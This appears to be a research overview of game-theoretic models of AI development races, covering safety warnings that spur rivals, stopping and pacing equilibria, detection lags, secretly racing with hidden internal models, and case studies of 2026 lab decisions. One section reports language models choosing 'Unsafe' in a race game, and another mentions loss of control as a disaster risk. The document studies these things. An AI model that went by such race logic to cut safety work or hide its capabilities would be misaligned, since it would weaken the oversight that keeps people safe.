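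The difference arises because progress in the staged models brings the finish closer and makes the next dollar more valuable, whereas in Doraszelski's model it partly substitutes for further spending. A single training run is more like the staged models because it has a planned end, so being further along is a reason to continue. A developer's wider search for better methods is closer to Doraszelski's model, since success could come at any time and nobody knows how much work is left. A company that is behind could therefore have good reason both to abandon a training run and to spend more on research.

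Laboratory evidence for the staged models is weak. *Racing with uncertainty* had people play the 1987 race of Harris and Vickers. Players who were level invested more near the end, as the theory predicts. But leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and wider gaps didn't turn the race into a monopoly. Many players carried on even though they knew how far behind they were, which AI developers usually don't know.

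## Whether news of a rival's lead slows or speeds a developer

In a shutdown attack, proof of a hidden block can only discourage the other miners. A miner can't avoid the race by finding a competing block sooner, and a miner already running all its machines can't speed up much. An AI developer can often speed up by taking chips and staff from other projects, cutting testing, or bringing its next training run forward.

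Under the stopping rule, a developer compares a model's expected revenue with the cost of finishing it. The decision to accelerate depends on how much revenue the extra speed would add. News of a rival's lead lowers the model's expected revenue, but it can raise the amount that extra speed would add.

Suppose the winner of a market earns $100 million and the others earn nothing. The developer needs another $25 million to finish its run, or $35 million to finish it sooner.

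| Rival's position | Chance of winning at planned pace | Chance if faster | Profit at planned pace | Profit if faster | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 60% | 65% | $35m | $30m | Continue as planned |
| Narrow lead | 20% | 40% | −$5m | $5m | Accelerate |
| Wide lead | 5% | 7% | −$20m | −$28m | Stop |

If the developer could only continue or stop, it would stop whenever the rival led, but if it could also accelerate, it would stop only when the lead was wide. If it knows that the rival leads but not by how much, it should accelerate rather than stop only when it is at least about 85 percent sure that the lead is narrow.

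### A warning that also reveals progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory whose tests may have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into software. The laboratory also knows whether its research is advanced. If it has the evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the hazard is real, and defenders respond by fixing the vulnerable software. It also suggests, without proving, that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced laboratories find hazards more often. A competitor that reads the warning then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

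Let q be the competitor's belief that the sender is advanced. Accelerating gains the competitor v_H if the sender is advanced and a smaller amount, v_L, if it isn't. It costs c, plus a further h in expected losses from accidents, because the hazard is now known to be real. The competitor should accelerate when

q > (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

When q is high enough, a developer under the stopping rule gives up, while Ding's competitor, which has no option to stop, speeds up.

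In Ding's worked case, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so the cutoff is 0.6. Without any news, the competitor puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 22 percent, and it would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating. Among laboratories that have found a hazard, 70 percent are advanced. If all of these laboratories had to publish, the competitor would accelerate after every warning and gain 1 on average. A competitor that ignored the hazard (h = 0) would have a cutoff of only 0.3.

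### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

When publication is voluntary, the competitor has to consider which laboratories choose to publish. If the competitor accelerates, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 3, because it has a valuable lead to lose, and any other laboratory's payoff falls by only 1. Let b be a laboratory's return from publishing, including its benefit from better defences and any outside reward. Preparing a warning also reduces the laboratory's payoff, for example through the work of checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. This reduction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 12, and only the laboratory knows its own.

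Let x be the fraction of warnings after which the competitor accelerates. An advanced laboratory publishes a warning when its preparation cost is below b − 3x, and any other laboratory publishes when its cost is below b − x. With b = 4 and a preparation cost of 3, an advanced laboratory stays silent about a hazard that a less advanced one would report.

The competitor can't settle on either pace. If it never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, q would be 0.7 after a warning, and it would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that q would drop to 0.44, and accelerating would lose money. In equilibrium it accelerates just often enough to keep q at the cutoff, where it is indifferent. The odds that a sender is advanced must then be 0.6 to 0.4:

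0.7(b − 3x) / [0.3(b − x)] = 0.6 / 0.4, so x = b / 6.6.

Above b = 6.6, the competitor accelerates after every warning. Ding compares a value on each side of that limit.

| | b = 4 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Other laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Chance that the sender of a warning is advanced | 60.0% | 60.9% |
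| Chance that the competitor accelerates after a warning | 60.6% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The competitor doesn't literally have to choose at random. If competitors differ in what acceleration costs them, only those with low costs will speed up, and a larger reward for reporting still leads to more warnings and more acceleration.

A larger reward barely changes who sends warnings. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of laboratories as before would therefore miss that competitors were accelerating more often. In this example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, while acceleration raises the chance by 4 points. Warnings do more harm than good when competitors accelerate after more than three quarters of them, which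 happens when b is above 4.95.

A laboratory with no outside reward never reaches that point. It would suffer from an accident too, so it won't pay to publish a warning that makes one more likely. Its return in the worked case is only 0.75, and the competitor accelerates after 11 percent of warnings. (At a return that low, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because laboratories expect a competitor to treat any warning as proof of an advanced sender.)

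A confidential channel to defenders reduces the problem. Suppose that a laboratory with b = 4 can instead report privately for a return of 3.75. An advanced laboratory that reports privately gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3x, where x is the chance that competitors accelerate after a public warning. It is therefore indifferent between the two options when x is 8.3 percent. If x were higher, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and public warnings would no longer signal progress. The chance of acceleration after a public warning therefore drops from 60.6 to 8.3 percent, and warnings reduce accidents more than six times as much as before.

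Ding assumes that the private channel never leaks. A leak would bring back some of the acceleration.

### When disclosure deters

Ding's result depends on v_H being larger than v_L, meaning speed is worth more to the competitor when the sender is ahead. This holds while the competitor can still catch up. If the lead is insurmountable, v_H is smaller than v_L and the rule reverses. If the two values are swapped in the worked case, the competitor accelerates only if q is below 0.4, so news of progress slows it down.

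Ding contrasts the warning model with two 2026 papers. One is a version of Kocourek's patent-race paper, co-written with Kováč, which works out when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. In the other, *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races* by Shao, Wu and Zhang, a competitor learns from a leader's milestone that the research is feasible, which encourages it, and that the leader is further ahead, which discourages it. Firms in this model disclose their milestones when the discouragement is stronger.

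If firms choose what to publish in this way, their announcements will deter rivals more often than leaks do, because a leak may reveal a milestone that a firm hid to avoid encouraging rivals.

In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024), Yue Zhang expects that a drug company that hears of a competitor's interim success may cut its own research or increase it, depending on how strong the competitor is. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti argued in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (2000) that a leader can also discourage others by making the race longer. Their argument relies on patent rules, but AI developers can sell a model without first winning a patent.

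A firm's silence can also deter its rival. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that must complete two stages of research, without knowing whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but the other firm can then use the solution to start on the second stage. If the first firm keeps quiet, it can work on the second stage alone, but it risks having to share the first reward. Neither firm can see whether the other has succeeded or quit.

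In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success, withholds a later one, and quits if it has found nothing by a certain date. Withholding works because the other firm is growing doubtful that success is possible. Suppose both firms start out 50 percent confident that the first stage can be solved, and that if it can, each would take a year on average to solve it. After six months without success, a firm's own failure lowers its confidence to 38 percent. If the other firm would have disclosed a success by then, its silence lowers that confidence further, to 27 percent. Disclosing a success would raise the other firm's confidence to 100 percent and also give it the solution. A firm that succeeds shortly before the other is due to quit therefore does better to withhold its success until the other has left.

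According to Song and Zhao, one firm's success always helped the other in earlier models of this kind, because firms could not hide a success or because disclosing it shared the technology. When firms can hide their successes, a late success no longer helps the competitor.

An AI company that wants to discourage a competitor needs to know what the competitor doubts. A successful demonstration of a training method may bring the competitor back into the race if it doubted that the method works, but may persuade it to leave if it already believed in the method and doubted only that it could win.

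### People who fall behind in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can see a competitor's position. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and in every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did.

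A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often.

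The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result is barely significant when the analysis controls for a player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). The effect is also small. A player who chooses Safe while the opponent chooses Unsafe falls half a step behind in one round, which by these estimates would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 54 percent. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

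The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If a player who had just chosen Safe had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next, an Unsafe move by the opponent would raise that chance to about 65 percent. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the estimate falls by more than half and just misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players took more risks throughout.

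The rules also give a trailing player a reason to choose Unsafe that has little to do with catching up. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. A real AI developer that cuts testing because it is losing could still cause an accident and have to pay for it.

Nobody in the experiment could stop, so it can't show whether a large deficit makes people give up. In the earlier laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's race, many laggards carried on, which suggests that a large deficit often doesn't. But both experiments involve small sums of money and people who don't run companies.

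### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game against each other and compared them with the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
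| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it doesn't play like a person. The opponent's previous move was by far the best predictor of a human's next choice, but it barely helped predict GPT-5.4-nano's. Individual people also varied much more than different runs of the same model.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position.

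Pham and colleagues suspect that sorting explains the reversal. Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so players who often choose it tend to end up ahead. The same sorting could hide a real effect of falling behind among humans, and would help explain why the estimate of that effect varies so much between analyses.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven in the comparison, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. The seven may have done better, but a model's choice of Unsafe isn't good evidence of how it responds to a lead unless it knows who is leading. For now, simulated races between language models are a poor guide to how companies would react.

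### OpenAI after the Mythos announcement

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 resembles the warning in Ding's model, but Anthropic also published test scores, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. OpenAI, its closest competitor, released several security products over the following month.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives selected defenders more capable or less restricted models |
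| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 9 April | Axios reports that OpenAI is finalising a restricted security product |
| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders and expands the programme |
| About 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 7 May | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |

The dates suggest that OpenAI wasn't responding to Anthropic, even though its release came soon after Anthropic's announcement, as Khaleej Times reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model*. OpenAI's programme was already two months old when Anthropic made its announcement, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported only two days afterwards that the new product was nearly ready. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) traced the work back to 2023 and didn't mention Anthropic, but that omission is weak evidence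 because a company has an obvious reason not to credit a competitor.

GPT-5.4-Cyber was also an existing model that OpenAI had adjusted for security work. Releasing it to more defenders is different from speeding up a training run, and Ding warns against counting the two as the same response. GPT-5.5 was a new model, but it came out a little over two weeks after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). That is very little time for a large training run, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun this one before 7 April. The announcement could have moved the release date, but Ding says public records can't establish whether it did.

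Axios first reported that the restricted product was a staggered release of OpenAI's next model, then corrected the story to say that the product was separate from that model. A competitor relying on the first version would have thought that OpenAI was copying Anthropic's whole approach to releasing models.

The episode is more informative about the size of the lead. Within two days of the announcement, researchers at the security firm Aisle found that widely available models could already detect some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had detected. A month after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos was narrowly ahead on one major test. At least in security work, then, competitors could contest the lead, and Ding expects acceleration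 when they can. But OpenAI could have closed the gap without changing its plans.

Publicity makes Anthropic's motive for the warning harder to judge. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the way Anthropic presented the model "fear-based marketing". If Anthropic expected the warning to attract customers, that gain is an outside reward in Ding's model, and the guarantee that voluntary warnings reduce accidents no longer applies.

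### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort

There is better evidence that news of a competitor led to extra effort in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

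According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It then set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems. The company says it did so because of the rumours and a sudden improvement in the model, which had been in training since 28 August. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

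In this case the developer names the news as a cause, which OpenAI never did after Mythos. But nobody can separate the effect of the news from that of the improved model. A company whose model was suddenly much better at mathematics would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. The rumours may have brought the attempt forward by days or weeks, or influenced the choice of problems.

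The rumours were also wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had used several AI models to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They hadn't solved Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI believed they had until it finished its own work and contacted them to offer a joint announcement.

Under the shutdown rule, a developer that believes a competitor has already won should be less willing to spend money on the same prize, but OpenAI spent more. It says it doesn't intend to claim the prize and wanted to show how fast AI was progressing, which a second proof could also do. The rumours may also have worked like the milestones in Shao, Wu and Zhang's model, by suggesting that AI could now solve problems of this difficulty. OpenAI's own success had that effect during the project. After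 its agents solved a version of the Euler problem, it moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster gives a different account of how OpenAI's effort began. According to Scientific American, he believes OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and alleges that it turned to "forcing", the outside push on the fluid, after hearing about the pair's work. If so, the news redirected an existing effort. Quanta Magazine reported that his statement also appeared to suggest that OpenAI or its agents might have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI denies seeing any of it before publication, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools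 on unpublished discoveries. The dispute also makes it harder to tell whether news of a lead had any effect, because stolen or leaked methods would speed up a competitor on their own.

The decision was also much smaller than deciding to retrain. OpenAI had a model that was already in training work on new problems for a few days, and could have stopped the agents at any time. Restarting a training run in response to the same rumours would have cost far more and taken months to pay off, and OpenAI might well have learned in the meantime that the rumours were false.

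News of a competitor also hurried Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August and planned to spend more time making it readable. When they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they published three papers late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of them, calling it "AI slop".

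## Stopping when a rival's stop is seen late

A miner that keeps going during a shutdown attack risks little more than its own electricity bill, but an AI developer that does so may also raise the risk of a disaster that would ruin both it and its competitors, such as losing control of a powerful model. A developer that stops still faces that risk if a competitor continues.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes an enforceable agreement so hard.

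Their model has two firms. Each firm's technology improves at the same steady speed until the firm stops, and a stop is permanent. While either firm continues, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

The next table uses the rates from one of their examples, with a year as the unit of time. Progress raises a firm's own profit by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 percent. The disaster rate is 1 per year, or a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Each entry is the value to one firm, in years of its current profit.

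| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10.0 | 0.74 |
| Firm never stops | 1.67 | 1.18 |

A developer does best to copy its rival, because stopping gives up growth in exchange for safety, and the developer gets that safety only when its rival has stopped too. In a shutdown attack, by contrast, a miner has more reason to stop when the others continue, because they will end the standstill without its help. Stopping also saves the miner electricity whatever the others do.

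### How far the race goes when firms see everything

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper bound. A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares the rate at which its profit would grow with the disaster rate. The bound is the first moment when the disaster rate reaches the rate of profit growth for a firm that is level with a rival that has stopped. Past that point, neither firm would want to continue alone. Either firm can then end the race by stopping, because the other will see it and stop too.

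The lower bound comes from the same comparison for a firm whose rival never got started. The race can't end sooner than that, because the last firm still going always has at least as much to gain from progress as such a monopolist. (This assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from one's own.)

In the example in which the firms split a prize, let b be the rate at which a firm's progress enlarges its prize, c the sensitivity of its share to its lead, λ₀ the disaster rate at the start and κ the growth rate of that disaster rate. The upper bound is then

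(1/κ) ln[(b + c/2) / λ₀].

The bounds below are for b = 0.3, c = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, which are among the values Fudenberg and Koh plot.

| When both firms stop | Years from the start | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Date they would choose together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

The two firms would choose the earliest date if they could commit to it, because growing together doesn't change their shares. Each keeps racing because it hopes to take some of the other's share. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both stop at the upper bound. Perfect observation therefore guarantees the firms will stop, but in this example a disaster will probably come first.

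The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If advanced technology stays dangerous after development ends, a firm faces the existing risk whether or not it stops, so it cares only about how much risk further development would add. A severe but constant danger then can't stop the race. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology makes the race longer, since the firms have less of a future to protect.

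### A random detection lag

Real developers learn of a rival's stop late, if at all. Fudenberg and Koh add a random detection lag, with the same chance of discovery in every short interval. The detection rate is δ, so the average lag is 1/δ. A firm that stops first loses sales to its rival's improving technology during the lag and remains exposed to the disaster.

If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and the disaster is certain. Write α for the rate at which progress raises a firm's own profit, β for the rate at which it lowers the rival's, λ for a constant disaster rate and r for the discount rate. (In the mining formulas, λ was the block rate and r compared two currencies.) Endless racing is an equilibrium when δ is below

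rα / (λ − α + β).

For the rates in the first table, this threshold is 1/15, or an average lag of 15 years. If the lag is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, unless a disaster comes first. At a disaster rate of 2 per year, the lag could be as long as 35 years. Detection can be slower when the technology is more dangerous, because racing then loses more of its value than stopping first does.

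Each firm would still rather stop second, so both may delay stopping. The delay is short when detection is fast, because the firm that stops second gains only what it earns during the lag, while both lose by delaying. The expected overshoot beyond the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

A fifteen-year limit is very easy to meet. By this account, developers who were sure their rivals would act sensibly could manage with the satellite pictures and rumors they have now.

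### Doubts about the rival

The limit becomes much stricter when a firm thinks its rival might never stop, no matter what it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and use "trust" to mean a firm's belief that its rival is rational. Let ℓ be the odds that the rival is rational, so a probability of 20 percent gives ℓ = 0.25.

Two rational firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at a time that each expects, or one can go first and hope that the other follows. Write

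- B for the value when both stop at once,
- R for the value when both race forever,
- A for the value of stopping beside a rival that never stops,
- W for the value of racing on beside a rival that has stopped, until one notices,
- F for the value of stopping first when the rival will follow once it notices.

A firm will stop at the expected time, rather than wait for confirmation, if

ℓ ≥ (R − A) / (B − W).

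It will go first, rather than race forever, if

ℓ ≥ (R − A) / (F − R).

Both fractions have the same numerator, which is what a firm loses by stopping beside a crazy rival. In the example, R is 1.18, A is 0.74 and B is 10. Faster detection raises both W and F, so it raises the threshold for stopping together and lowers the threshold for going first.

When detection is fairly slow, the threshold for stopping together is the lower of the two. If trust is below both thresholds, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is between the two, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. If it is above both, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most (upper threshold / ℓ)². For example, with an average lag of six months, that limit is 12 percent if each firm gives the other a 20 percent chance of being rational, and under 1 percent if each gives it a 50 percent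 chance.

Faster detection can do harm because it reduces what a developer loses by waiting for confirmation. The next table shows this for ℓ = 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational. Racing forever is worth 1.18 at any lag.

| Average lag | Stop at the expected time | Wait for confirmation instead | Stop first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | Stopping together is possible |
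| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Both race forever |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | Going first beats racing forever |

If a firm sees its rival's stop three years late, waiting for proof adds so much risk that the firm would rather stop on time. With a one-year lag, waiting is the better choice, but if both firms wait for the other to stop, neither does, and neither wants to go first. With a three-month lag, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make going first worthwhile. The better choice changes at lags of about 28 months and 7 months.

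An 8 percent chance can be enough for a firm to consider stopping because, in this example, a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Faster detection does harm only if the firms give each other between about a 7 and a 12 percent chance of being rational. With more trust than that, shortening the lag takes them directly from the middle zone to the top one. The result is a good reason to doubt that more monitoring always helps, but the range is too narrow to make it a strong argument against monitoring.

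### When firms can slow down and speed up again

A developer can resume a paused training run, so most pauses are poorly described as permanent stops. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change how fast they develop capability at any time, from a full pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed s between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, even during a pause.

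Racing means full speed at all times. Pacing means that the leading firm waits for safety when it can, and that the two firms eventually advance together at speed s. With a constant disaster rate λ above the safety line, two cutoffs determine what happens:

- below (1 − s)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing isn't;
- between (1 − s)(α − β) and (1 − s)α, both are equilibria;
- above (1 − s)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

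When both firms slow from full speed to s, each gives up profit growth of (1 − s)α but gets back (1 − s)β because its rival has slowed too. Pacing is worthwhile for the pair if the disaster rate exceeds the difference. A firm that slows down beside a rival that never will gets nothing back, so it needs the disaster rate to exceed the whole of (1 − s)α. (If the danger grows with the distance from safety, an average called the effective hazard takes the place of λ.)

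The next table keeps α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 and gives disaster rates per year.

| Speed of safety (s) | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier because the firms give up less by matching it. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the middle zone of trust. If firms can respond to past behaviour, they can sustain pacing in this range by each pacing as long as the other does and threatening to race forever if the other ever stops.

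A rival that keeps racing may still pace later, because in the pacing equilibrium the firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, then slows down. A rival that will never pace behaves the same way until it catches up, so the leader has to decide whether to slow down without knowing which kind of rival it faces. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that will never pace earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing.

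### How hidden models weaken pacing

A developer that tests its models in private can also race in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an internal advance becomes public after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of L(1 − s) before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead after the rival responds.

Pacing can't be sustained at any lag if the disaster rate is too low, but it can be sustained at every lag if the rate is above the upper cutoff. Between these rates, pacing can be sustained only up to a maximum lag. The next table gives that maximum, calculated from the paper's formula with s = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The discount rate is 30 percent because the model requires it to be above α − β.

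| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.125 or less | none |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | any |

Near the lower cutoff, a few months of secrecy are enough to make pacing fail. If developers kept their best models for internal use only, L would have no limit, and only a high disaster rate could sustain pacing.

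This version of the model assumes that a hidden advance earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. Neither assumption is realistic, because unreleased models have already caused serious security incidents and a developer can use a hidden model to speed up its own research. Including the earlier danger in the model would probably make secret racing less attractive, while including the faster research would make it more attractive.

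### Which information helps

Earlier work was less favourable to information about rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models developers who each choose, once, how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely, because developers neglect safety. A developer that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small sacrifice of safety could win the race, but one that doesn't know its position can't count on that.

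Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) studies how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects their investment in safety. Roussel and colleagues cite both papers for the view that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, and less tempted when the winner's advantage is smaller.

These results are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's. In a race where everyone chooses once, nobody can respond to a rival's restraint, so news about the rival can only change how hard a developer tries to win. When developers can respond, news that a rival has slowed down gives them a reason to do the same. An inspector who confirmed that a training run had stopped, without revealing how good the developer's models were, would provide this useful information and little that was harmful. But to detect secret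 racing, the inspector would have to measure capabilities, and publishing the measurements would also show who was just behind.

Roussel and colleagues model a similar one-time choice in which two states each either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause. C is the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit from winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the model's uncertainty setting σ at 0.1 or 0.2, the paper's formulas give these thresholds.

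| Uncertainty about what it takes to succeed | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Moderate (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

A state can have a self-interested reason to support a moratorium if it thinks losing control would be a few times as bad as winning would be good. Between the two thresholds, each state does best to copy the other, so the problem is again one of trust. Uncertainty helps because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race.

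A wide lead changes when each state should pause. With low uncertainty and a front-runner that would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, the front-runner should pause even against a racing rival when C is above 1.4. The laggard should join it only when C is above 3.6. Between those values, the laggard races because the front-runner's pause gives it a chance to win. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing surveys, open letters and the creation of safety institutes. That evidence suggests that concern is rising, but it can't establish whether any government's estimate of C has passed a threshold.

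In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay releasing its AI to learn from a rival's experience whether the technology is safe. A rival who goes ahead then gives the firm a reason to wait, as in the shutdown attack. The paper also finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms in a large enough market race even when reaching artificial general intelligence would have a negative expected value for them.

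### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is a real case to which these models can be applied. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

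*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety and security projects. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

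Amodei's reasoning resembles that of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which cites an earlier essay as its motivation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. But Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety as given, whereas Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Moving staff to safety work is an attempt to raise s. If it succeeded, it would also make pacing easier for competitors, at least to the extent that Anthropic shared the results.

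Competitors could verify very little of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies to pretraining and not to all of Anthropic's research. The company's chips could therefore stay in use. A competitor that didn't know the original schedule couldn't tell a postponed run from one always planned for January. The staff transfers are probably the easiest part to confirm, because employees talk to former colleagues, and the 14-day wait is probably the hardest, because it concerns how Anthropic uses a model internally.

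The delay is also short compared with any plausible detection lag. If rivals take three months on average to confirm a stop independently, they have a 37 percent chance of doing so within six weeks and a 14 percent chance within two weeks. A competitor that waited for confirmation before slowing down would usually find that Anthropic had already resumed training.
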